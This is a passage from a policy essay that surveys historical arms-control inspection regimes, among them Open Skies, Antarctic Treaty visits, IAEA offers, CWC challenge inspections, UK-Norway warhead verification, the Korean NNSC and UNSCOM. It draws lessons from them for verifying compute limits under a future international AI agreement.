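The second complaint was about spying. The Moscow Times (2021) reported the Trump administration's claim that Moscow had "weaponized" the treaty by using its flights to pick out critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe as targets. Some American military and intelligence officials also worried that better digital cameras would help Russia make up for its weaker satellites. The Congressional Research Service records the reply that the cameras were ordinary commercial models within the treaty's limit, and that their pictures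 were less sharp than those satellite companies sell. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the resolution of commercial satellite pictures at 25 cm. If Russia could buy sharper pictures of an American power station than it could take, the extra harm from its flights must have been small.

A stronger argument for leaving was that the United States did not need the pictures, because its own satellites were better, as analysts had said when it signed. But it was still making nearly three times as many treaty flights over Russia as Russia made over the United States, and its allies, which did need the pictures, opposed the withdrawal. On balance the case for staying looks better, although the Biden administration, which was more sympathetic to the treaty, also declined to return. In 2021 it told allies that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the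 "wrong message".

### How one exit led to another

After the United States left the treaty, NATO countries could still fly over Russia and might pass their pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Moscow asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not share data on Russia with the Americans and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. On 22 December 2020, Moscow gave them until 1 January to agree. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, and in January Russia began to withdraw. Its membership ended on 18 December 2021.

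Moscow set such a short deadline that it may already have decided to leave. Its worry about the data was still reasonable, because nobody could have checked whether a NATO member had given a copy to the United States, its most important ally. Any AI agreement that shares inspection results widely would have the same problem if one of the leading states left. The others could not take back the results they had already shared, and they would have good reason to stop sharing more.

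Rejoining the Open Skies Treaty is much harder for the United States than leaving it was. President Trump withdrew without giving Congress the advance notice that American law required, and no one stopped him. President Biden would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate to rejoin in the usual way. Meanwhile, the Air Force had sent both its observation aircraft to storage in Arizona.

The treaty is still in force for 32 countries. Their representatives meet in Vienna every month and held a review conference in October 2025. They can still legally fly, but few places are left where a flight would be worth the expense. NATO members do not fly over each other. Graef expected them to fly over Belarus and Ukraine instead, and perhaps Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The war has since closed Ukraine's airspace. Belarus has no aircraft of its own, and its foreign ministry says that Germany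 and Romania refused even to discuss renting it one, according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA (2025). The ministry estimates that the two exits cut the area open to flights by 80%.

Mutual inspection is particularly vulnerable to withdrawal because each side admits inspectors mainly so that it can send its own. Once one side stops, the other soon does too. Britain also lost its Euratom inspectors when it withdrew, but it had to leave a common market to do so, as France would. The United States lost some goodwill and the use of two old aircraft when it left Open Skies. An AI agreement might last longer if a state that expelled the inspectors also lost something it wanted, such as access to chips.

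Notice periods offer some protection because they give everyone else warning that something may be about to change. Russia's withdrawal took six months. That may be long enough to respond to a government that wants to build more missiles, but a developer that already has the chips could complete a large training run soon after the inspectors left.

### Have satellites made the flights unnecessary?

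Commercial satellites have largely replaced Open Skies for finding a tank base or a large building site. They pass over every country without needing permission or 72 hours' notice, and no government can opt out of being photographed. The OSCE's account for the treaty's twentieth anniversary already described satellite images as making the flights less and less viable.

Aircraft still have some advantages over satellites. They can fly under cloud, and for a country that has neither, an aircraft costs less than a satellite. Their photographs also have a standing that purchased images lack, because both governments know when, where and with what camera the crew took them. Buyers of satellite images depend on a few companies, and most of those companies' governments could order them to stop selling. An excluded state checking on the United States would therefore be unwise to rely entirely on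 American companies for its images.

### What could an aircraft see of a data centre?

An aerial camera limited to 30 cm resolution would show a data centre's halls, cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation, and repeated flights would show how fast it was growing. An infrared scanner could show which cooling units were hot, and so whether the halls behind them were in use. The treaty has always allowed such scanners, although its members were using only cameras when Graef wrote. None of this would reveal model weights or how a developer trains its systems, so even a nervous government would risk little by allowing the flights.

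Analysts could also estimate the number of chips. Suppose that a site uses 100 megawatts and that each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100. The site then holds about 70,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time they need to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is

10²⁴ ÷ (70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 36,000 seconds, or about 10 hours

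With 72 hours' notice, the operator could therefore complete a forbidden run and return to serving ordinary customers two days before the aircraft arrived. A run as large as Belfield's figure for GPT-4 would take this site about eight days, but the operator could pause it for the visit. Shorter notice would help a little, though heat looks the same whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

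Flights would not find small sites either. The same draft would leave at most 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Those would give off about 22 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as ten electric ovens, which no aircraft could pick out in a city.

Overflights would be most useful for checking whether a country had left a very large data centre off its declaration. Excluded states could do this themselves, without anyone on board who understands AI. But China might not agree to overflights. American data centres already appear in planning applications, company accounts and local newspapers, so China might well conclude, as the Soviet Union did in 1955, that the United States had more to gain.

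## Have states without a technology ever inspected those that hold it?

The Open Skies Treaty let small states photograph the great powers' territory from the air. In Antarctica, small states can inspect the great powers' buildings in person, and they have done so since 1963. Elsewhere, such inspections have been much more limited. The nuclear-armed states have opened a few civil plants to the IAEA. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise inspection of any other, but none ever has. Norway has worked out how a non-nuclear state might observe a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead, but it practised with a mock weapon.

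### Any station, on any day

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. Article VII, reproduced in Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* (1967), lets each consultative party send observers to inspect. Consultative parties are members that have a vote because they do substantial research in Antarctica. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 29 of them and notes that they may also inspect from the air. The observers are nationals of the state that sends them, and no host can refuse them entry.

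New Zealand made the first inspection under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, at two American stations. The United States inspected two Soviet stations, among others, the following year. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the former State Department official William Muntean, counts 60 inspections up to February 2020. The United States made 17 of them, and Britain made eight but covered 138 sites. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three, so the practice continued and spread after the Cold War. China has made two inspections, in 1990 and 2015.

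Muntean led the American team that in 2020 inspected a station China was building on Inexpressible Island, as well as South Korean and Italian stations. Washington had told the other parties who the inspectors were but not where they were going. It gave the first station about 36 hours' notice, and only as a courtesy. The team saw every part of the stations and found no weapons. The same season, an Australian team travelled 10,000 kilometres to inspect six stations belonging to South Korea, Germany, China, Russia and Belarus. One of its members told the Australian Antarctic Division that nobody had kept the team out of any part of the stations.

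Governments tolerate inspections in Antarctica mainly because their stations there contain little worth hiding. They also don't have to admit inspectors to their home territory. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the treaty freezes their claims, so they had a strong interest in making sure nobody built a military base on land they could not police. Inspectors have also been careful to be polite. They publish their reports, and the Australians let the host governments comment first.

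The American negotiator, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that Antarctica would provide practical experience for later agreements, including one on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspections in Antarctica in 1959, but in 1963 it refused to accept seven a year at home. Accepting inspections in a place with few secrets evidently did not make it willing to accept them on its own territory, where it had far more to hide.

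The Antarctic inspectors are not really outsiders either. In 2020 only 29 of the treaty's 54 members, the consultative parties, had the right to inspect, because the others did too little research of their own. Inspections can also be very rare. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* records that nobody inspected Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, on the ground between 1983 and 2020. The declarations that inspectors rely on are also incomplete. Only ten of the consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before 2023, and China filed none from 2017 to 2022.

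Muntean wants more attention paid to equipment with both civil and military uses, such as telescopes and satellite ground stations. Free access helps least with this equipment, because an inspector can walk all the way round a satellite dish without learning whose signals it receives. Wasil and colleagues expect inspectors in data centres to face a similar problem.

### Was the nuclear powers' offer a check or a gesture?

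While governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that its inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and might expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to put American civil nuclear plants under the same safeguards. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* calls the offer critical to getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

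The other four recognised nuclear powers eventually made offers too. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* gives the same motive for Britain's offer. The IAEA Bulletin (1988) lists further reasons held by diplomats in Vienna. For example, inspections in nuclear-armed states would help to confirm what these states had shipped to others, and would give new inspectors somewhere to train.

The American agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, leaves out anything with "direct national security significance", and the United States decides what that covers. The United States also lists the plants eligible for inspection, adding or removing them as it sees fit, and the IAEA chooses from that list. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the list has included more than 250 plants that the commission licenses. The IAEA has inspected twelve of them since 1980.

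The other nuclear powers see few inspectors either. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists the plants where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2022:

| State | Plants | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | Power reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | 3 | Fuel fabrication, reprocessing and enrichment plants |
| Russia | 1 | Storage site |
| United Kingdom | 3 | Enrichment plant, two storage sites |
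| United States | 1 | Storage site |

That makes ten plants in five countries, compared with 75 in Brazil and Argentina. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections. Hiroshima for Peace points out that China's and Russia's additional protocols don't provide for the extra visits that the IAEA can make in the United States, Britain and France.

The offers were only a symbolic check on the nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows these five states to have weapons, and the agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards, so an inspector in an American storage site has almost no violation to find. It makes sense for the IAEA to spend its money elsewhere. (Euratom provides the real scrutiny of France's civil plants.) The offers were still useful because they answered a complaint about fairness and helped to bring in countries whose membership mattered. But the countries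 that had complained got only the possibility of equal treatment, at whichever plant the IAEA might pick.

A leading AI state could make a similar offer, which might persuade companies in other countries that inspection is bearable. The offer would be useless for enforcing a limit on the leading state, because that state would exclude the data centres that mattered from inspection.

### How a challenge inspection would work

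The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all its members equally from having chemical weapons. The OPCW routinely inspects what members declare. Under Article IX, any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, whether declared or not, so Malta could demand one in the United States.

The state that suspects a violation sends its request and evidence to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors are OPCW staff. The accuser may also send an observer, who can be a national of its own or of a third country. The accused state should normally admit the observer. If it refuses, the inspection goes ahead and the final report records the refusal.

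The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused can't vote, but they still count towards the 41 if they sit on the Council. If both do, nine of the other 39 members could let the inspection go ahead by withholding their votes. A great power would struggle to find 31 governments willing to vote for stopping an inspection in that time.

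Once the inspectors arrive, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it has a right to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The treaty reconciles the two through managed access, which lets the host lock away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds access to something, it has to try to show in another way that it is complying. It can also dispute the boundary of the site and keep the inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they land, though they can watch the exits while they wait.

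With the 12 hours' warning, that comes to five days. Five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a nerve agent, but an AI developer could stop a training run and delete its records in an afternoon. The permission to log off computers hardly hinders a chemical inspector, but it would leave an AI inspector with almost nothing to inspect.

The report goes to every member, with an assessment of how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

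This design is attractive to excluded states partly because any government can force an inspection, and international staff do most of the inspecting. Even a state with no chemical industry can force one without having experts of its own. It learns little about the site beyond what it gets from its observer and the report.

### Why has nobody asked for one?

States have often suspected others of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without requesting a challenge inspection. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW.

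The most instructive case is Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus. Within a year there were reports of new chemical attacks and growing doubts about its declaration. Trapp, who helped to negotiate the convention and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks that members feared both the political risks of a challenge inspection and the damage a failed one would do to the procedure. With Syria's consent, the Director-General instead set up two teams, one to investigate attacks and one to examine the declaration. The teams did useful work, but the members had not negotiated their terms of reference, which left the teams open to accusations of bias.

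The Executive Council's power to stop an inspection can't have been the main obstacle to requesting one. In September 2013 the Council adopted a special rule for Syria. Any member could name a further site as part of the chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW would inspect it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. No one used that rule either, even though the Council had no power to intervene.

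A better explanation is that an accuser has a lot to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 80% sure that a site is making weapons, and that inspectors slowed by managed access would find the evidence half the time. If they find nothing, the government should still be 67% sure:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

Everyone else, though, will hear that international inspectors visited the site and found nothing. The accuser will have helped clear a state it still believes is guilty, and may have revealed its intelligence sources in doing so. It can also expect a demand for an inspection in return.

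*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. That seems legally right, and the coalition had already accepted far greater political risks than a failed inspection. More recently, RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* suggests that a third country could request an inspection on Ukrainian territory to gather evidence of Russian chemical attacks. Ukraine would presumably welcome the inspectors, so this may be the easiest way to use the procedure for the first time.

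The OPCW stays ready to conduct a challenge inspection and reports on its readiness to the Executive Council, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (OPCW, 2025). The right to request such an inspection has never been used. It might still deter cheats, but nobody can show that it does, and Syria cheated anyway. The organisation also depends on money from the states it may have to inspect. By November 2026 it was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

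Governments are reluctant to accuse one another, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose having unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection of an AI site. This is a good idea, but governments would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and a leading AI state would have every reason to press for one that rarely led to an inspection.

### Watching a warhead without seeing it

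The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes it legally awkward for states without nuclear weapons to inspect those of other states. Article I bars the nuclear powers from helping any other state make a nuclear weapon, and Article II bars the other states from seeking or receiving such help. If a British official showed a Norwegian inspector the inside of a warhead, even to prove that Britain was dismantling it, both countries might be breaking the treaty.

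In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether an inspection could avoid this. It was the first time that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had worked together on checking the dismantling of warheads. VERTIC, an independent research group in London, took part as an observer. The two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first two exercises, held in Norway in 2008 and 2009. They invented a treaty between Torland, a nuclear state that wanted to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Luvania, a non-nuclear state invited to watch it dismantle one. Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, so that nobody had to guard real weapon secrets from people who didn't know them. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

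Torland required inspectors to hand over their phones and watches, pass through a metal detector and (notionally) change into clothes it provided. They wrote on numbered notepads, which Torland read before giving them back. Torland's staff took all the measurements inside the secure area while the inspectors watched.

The inspectors could not watch the dismantling. They swept the empty workshop with radiation detectors and sealed its walls and openings. The bomb was then brought in inside a closed container. Afterwards, the inspectors checked everything that came out and swept the room again. If only one container gave off radiation, and it had always been in their sight or under their seals, it must hold what had been inside the bomb. Inspectors call this unbroken record a chain of custody.

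To stop the host from swapping the seals, the inspectors put a dab of glue and glitter on each one and photographed it, since nobody can reproduce a random scatter of glitter. Later they flicked between old and new photographs, which made any change easy to see. The glitter worked very well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles at all. Sheets also covered some of the tools, so the inspectors couldn't tell what was under them. The host's precautions had flaws too, because the inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

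Both teams nonetheless finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors were satisfied that the object they had first seen was the one that went through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it had been a nuclear bomb. The two countries call this the initialization problem and did not solve it. Torland could have passed every test by presenting a dummy containing some plutonium and keeping the real bomb.

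### Green light, red light

The inspectors' main instrument was an information barrier, which the two countries designed together. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a detailed measurement of them would reveal its exact composition, which a nuclear power may regard as secret. The barrier therefore takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, shows a green or red light, and then deletes the data.

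The first version recognised only cobalt. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a later version that measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in real plutonium. This ratio is high in plutonium for weapons. The inspector sees a green light if the ratio is above an agreed threshold and a red light if it is below, but never learns the measurements. Suppose the threshold is 10 to 1, an invented figure. A sample with 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of nearly 16 and gets a green light. Plutonium from used reactor fuel might have 60% and 25%, a ratio of 2.4, and would get a red light.

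The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could reset it before each measurement, every yes-or-no answer would halve the possible range of the secret value, and ten measurements of the same object would narrow that range about a thousandfold.

Each side also has to trust the box. The host fears that it secretly stores data, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the green light. The designers used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, so that the host could replace any module and the inspectors could take the old one away to examine. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which was easier to check. They tested the box on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with Euratom inspectors present, and on standard samples in 2014. Britain and Norway still describe it as a research tool and say it would be hard to use in a real inspection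 for several reasons.

### What changed when the host was less helpful

A third exercise, in December 2010, used the same imaginary treaty but took place at a British nuclear weapons site, in a low-security building that staff had fitted out to resemble a high-security one. This time the British played the host, and the planners told them to put security first and to offer nothing unless asked. The Norwegian inspectors included people who had worked for the OPCW.

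According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), Torland refused to hand over maps or to say how the weapon's container was built. It limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing safety rules, though it also found small groups easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes began in the room with the container, but their hosts counted from the entrance to the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the time. The two sides chose seals together at random, but both lost sight of them at points before anyone attached them to the container.

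The Norwegians left without a full picture of the building. They could not tell what route someone might use to remove material, or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. The planners had wanted a difficult host, so the exercise doesn't predict how Britain would really behave. It does show that inspectors' confidence depends on the host's cooperation as well as the treaty text. Inspectors using the same documents had been highly confident when the host was helpful, but this grudging host left the Norwegians confused without openly refusing to comply.

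Friendliness also carries a risk. Hosts and inspectors got on better as the first exercises progressed, and the 2015 paper warns that inspectors may mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the process. Researchers at King's College London, who studied the difference in six exercises with students, define confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports the opposite danger in a joint American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, where participants' confidence was easily disrupted.

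### More countries, but still no real warhead

Britain and Norway later joined with the United States and Sweden as the "Quad", which ran a role-playing inspection called LETTERPRESS. In its *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the group said it was building on the UK-Norway work. The larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) included more than 25 countries besides the United States, plus the European Union, according to *Progress Under the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Rioux-Lefebvre, Newman and Bieniawski, 2017). After working through an imaginary dismantling step by step, its members concluded in the *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that inspection by many countries should be possible, although tough challenges remain.

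All of these were exercises with invented scenarios. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, examines Britain's research as both "substance and performance". The phrase fits because such research lets a nuclear power show good faith without dismantling anything in front of foreign observers. But the technical results are useful whatever the motive, and Britain did learn from its partner, finding that the Norwegians challenged some of its long-standing opinions.

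### When the inspection spreads the technology

Coe and Vaynman worry about what a rival might learn, but inspectors from a state without the technology could also spread it. American inspectors at Votkinsk already knew how to build a missile, but a Norwegian who learned the dimensions of a warhead's core would take home information that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep from states without nuclear weapons. That would harm every country that relied on the treaty.

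This also weakens the inspection. To recognise a warhead, inspectors need to know roughly what one contains, and the treaty forbids anyone to tell them. The initialization problem is hard for any inspector, but harder for one without this knowledge. The host can also refuse almost any request by saying that the answer would spread weapons knowledge, and the inspector can't tell whether that is the real reason. The 2010 paper acknowledges that a host cannot always explain its reasoning, since the explanation might reveal the secret.

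The danger grows with the number of inspecting states. Suppose that each state's inspections carry a 2% chance of leaking something decisive. With two inspecting states, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. With thirty it is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

These figures are invented and treat the states as independent, but they show why letting every state inspect is riskier for weapons designs than for Antarctic stations. Excluded states could reduce the risk by sending one joint team, though most of them would then have to trust inspectors from other states.

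A leak of model weights would be worse in one respect than a leak of a warhead design. A state that stole the weights would need only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it, whereas a state that stole a warhead design would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years to make and is hard to hide.

Britain and Norway judged that inspectors from non-nuclear states could help to maintain the chain of custody, which means looking after seals, doors and containers. They found it unclear what role these inspectors could play in proving what the first container held. The equivalent in a data centre would be to let excluded states seal doors and count chips, while keeping them away from the model weights.

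## What goes wrong when inspectors answer to their governments?

Unlike the Norwegians who inspected Britain's mock warhead, inspectors in a real dispute usually come from governments with a reason to hope for a particular result. In Korea in the 1950s, inspectors from four countries split along Cold War lines and could rarely agree to investigate anything. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used a United Nations inspectorate to listen in on the government it was disarming. Visits by Britain, the United States and Russia to one another's biological laboratories alarmed American drug companies and never reached the Russian military sites that mattered most.

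### Four neutrals and no casting vote

The armistice that ended the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces. They could only rotate troops man for man and replace worn-out weapons piece for piece. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they complied. A country counted as neutral if its troops had not fought in Korea. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

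The commission had 20 inspection teams, and each pair of countries supplied half of every team's officers. Ten teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten waited at Panmunjom, on the front line, to investigate reported violations elsewhere.

In the North, the inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. Their counts always matched North Korea's figures exactly. In November 1953, Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, toured the border town of Sinuiju with about 30 people. They found boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another. A former adviser to the UN Command says there was strong evidence that military aircraft were entering by other routes. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection posts instead of five.

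The mobile teams should have covered those other routes, but a divided commission could not easily send them. In October 1953 the UN Command asked the commission to inspect an airfield where it believed North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a shipment could be possible and refused to send a team. When a team finally went, it found no crates. A Swiss officer asked for the flight log to see when the aircraft on the base had arrived, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak officers then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission reported nothing. It had also failed to agree on a report in August, after the North asked it to investigate prison camps in the South.

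With two members on each side and no casting vote, either pair could block an inspection or a finding. A larger commission with equal sides would have had the same problem. For anyone designing such a body, the rule for ties matters more than the number of members. In Korea a tie meant no inspection, whereas a tie would not stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Korean commission could also have published two conflicting reports when it could not agree on one, which would have given the world more information than no report did.

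The South was also at fault. Grafström found the UN Command careless with its reports in 1953, and from April 1954 the Command restricted inspectors much as the North did. American officials believed that the Polish and Czechoslovak teams were spying. Around the start of 1955, South Korea's police chief encouraged them to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, and by 9 June it had ordered the teams out. It blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. The North had filed 162 reports on combat equipment, none of them mentioning aircraft, while the Command had filed 1,969. Kim Bo-Young, a South Korean scholar whom Jonsson cites, argues that the real purpose was to prepare for bringing in modern weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The timing supports this argument,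 since the UN commander had proposed abolishing both the commission and the weapons ban in January 1955, and the Command cancelled the ban in June 1957. But the official reasons also had some basis, because the teams could not inspect the North, and a ban that nobody could check there mostly constrained the South.

Either way, the suspension broke the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual agreement. Sweden had wanted to leave the commission for some time, but it and Switzerland had refused to withdraw on American terms. Both still keep delegations at Panmunjom, but all inspection ended in 1956, according to the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis.

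### What American intelligence did with UNSCOM

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, could not deadlock in this way because its executive chairman could order an inspection. But it had few staff of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. According to a PBS documentary, no international agency had ever tried to disarm a country against its will. The people who knew how to find hidden weapons mostly worked for armed forces and intelligence services. Scott Ritter, one of UNSCOM's leading inspectors, told the Yale Oral History program that he had been a US Marine intelligence officer and had inspected Soviet missile sites under the INF Treaty.

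Iraq kept moving material away from inspectors, and in 1996 UNSCOM began listening to the radios of the security units that moved it. Israel supplied the scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks, according to Time. Britain and Israel helped decode the recordings. Since the same units protected Saddam Hussein, the inspectors learned a great deal about his security. In an interview reposted by the Global Policy Forum, Ritter said the inspectors threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety.

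In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automated equipment. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to control the intelligence. In a press report reposted by CASI, American officials said the reason was that UNSCOM's chairmen feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraqis found the portable scanners. From then on, only the chairman, Richard Butler of Australia, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the intercepts. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington gave them the parts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest.

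The Clinton administration confirmed that operation. In March 1999 the journalist Barton Gellman reported a second one, which American agencies had hidden from both Butler and his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. It collected Iraqi military communications unrelated to UNSCOM's task. An American official explained that the agencies "did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might not last. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* records that the White House and State Department refused to comment directly. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about the operation.

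How the United States used the material is less certain. Dixon, in the left-wing Australian paper Green Left, quotes a London Times report in which American officials said some of it had helped in the four-day bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press accounts barely agreed on which agencies were involved or what techniques they used. They also wrote that France and Russia, which did business with Iraq, had used inspectors as spies.

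UNSCOM's defenders reply that UN resolutions explicitly called on governments to help it with intelligence, and that Iraq caused the overlap by having the same units guard its weapons and its president. Ekeus insisted the UN had controlled the original operation. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied or helped others to spy, in remarks collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy. These are good answers for the first two years of eavesdropping, but they do not excuse an operation that the chairmen knew nothing about. And after March 1998, even in the first operation, Washington decided what UNSCOM needed to know.

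The spying only partly explains UNSCOM's collapse, though Vest and Madsen blame it. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq when the stories broke in January 1999. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* puts more weight on Iraq's refusal to cooperate and a growing split in the Security Council. But the stories made it much harder to send UNSCOM back.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees from a wide range of countries, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Their head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them nothing in return.

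UNMOVIC made more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003, and no comparable spying scandal has come to light. It found no significant stocks of banned weapons. The new recruitment rules had made the inspectors more independent, but the United States, the government with the most power to act, did not believe them and invaded. Its own search teams later found no significant stocks either.

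### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

Biology is a closer comparison with AI than missiles or uranium. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, explains that germ weapons can be grown in the same equipment as vaccines, antibiotics or yogurt, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Private companies own much of that equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no inspectors.

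In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons programme. Under British and American pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two countries to inspect. The fullest account of what followed is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
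|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Four Soviet research institutes |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American military sites and a vaccine contractor |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | British and American | Two Russian institutes and two chemical plants |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an American animal-disease laboratory |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool |

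On the first visits, Soviet officials kept inspectors out of some laboratories by claiming a quarantine, and said that machines for milling germs were for grinding salt. At one institute, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but their superiors denied it. In September 1992 the three governments formally agreed on terms for the visits. According to a briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia agreed to open any non-military site at any time, and a working group was to arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", with sampling and interviews.

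Later that year Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong, and the observers thought it superficial.

Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but within months Soviet officials expected return visits. Kelly calls this demand for reciprocity the first step in the erosion of Western confidence, because it shifted attention from Russia to the West, though he admits that it also kept the process going. In 1992 an American official, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said that Russian visits to civilian sites in the United States would depend on a good outcome in Russia. The visits in Russia were far from satisfactory, but the Russians were still allowed to visit Pfizer.

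Equal numbers of visits made little sense when most of the suspicious sites were in Russia. Suppose, using invented figures, that Russia had 40 such sites and the other two countries had four between them. If each visit to Russia gave Russia one in return, the West would have to accept 40 visits in order to inspect all 40 sites, and at least 36 of those visits would be to sites that were not suspicious or that Russia had already seen. The agreement also limited visits to four sites in each round, and Russia used this limit to keep inspectors away from neighbouring buildings. Two of the chemical plants shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, which Russia would open only if the visitors gave up another site.

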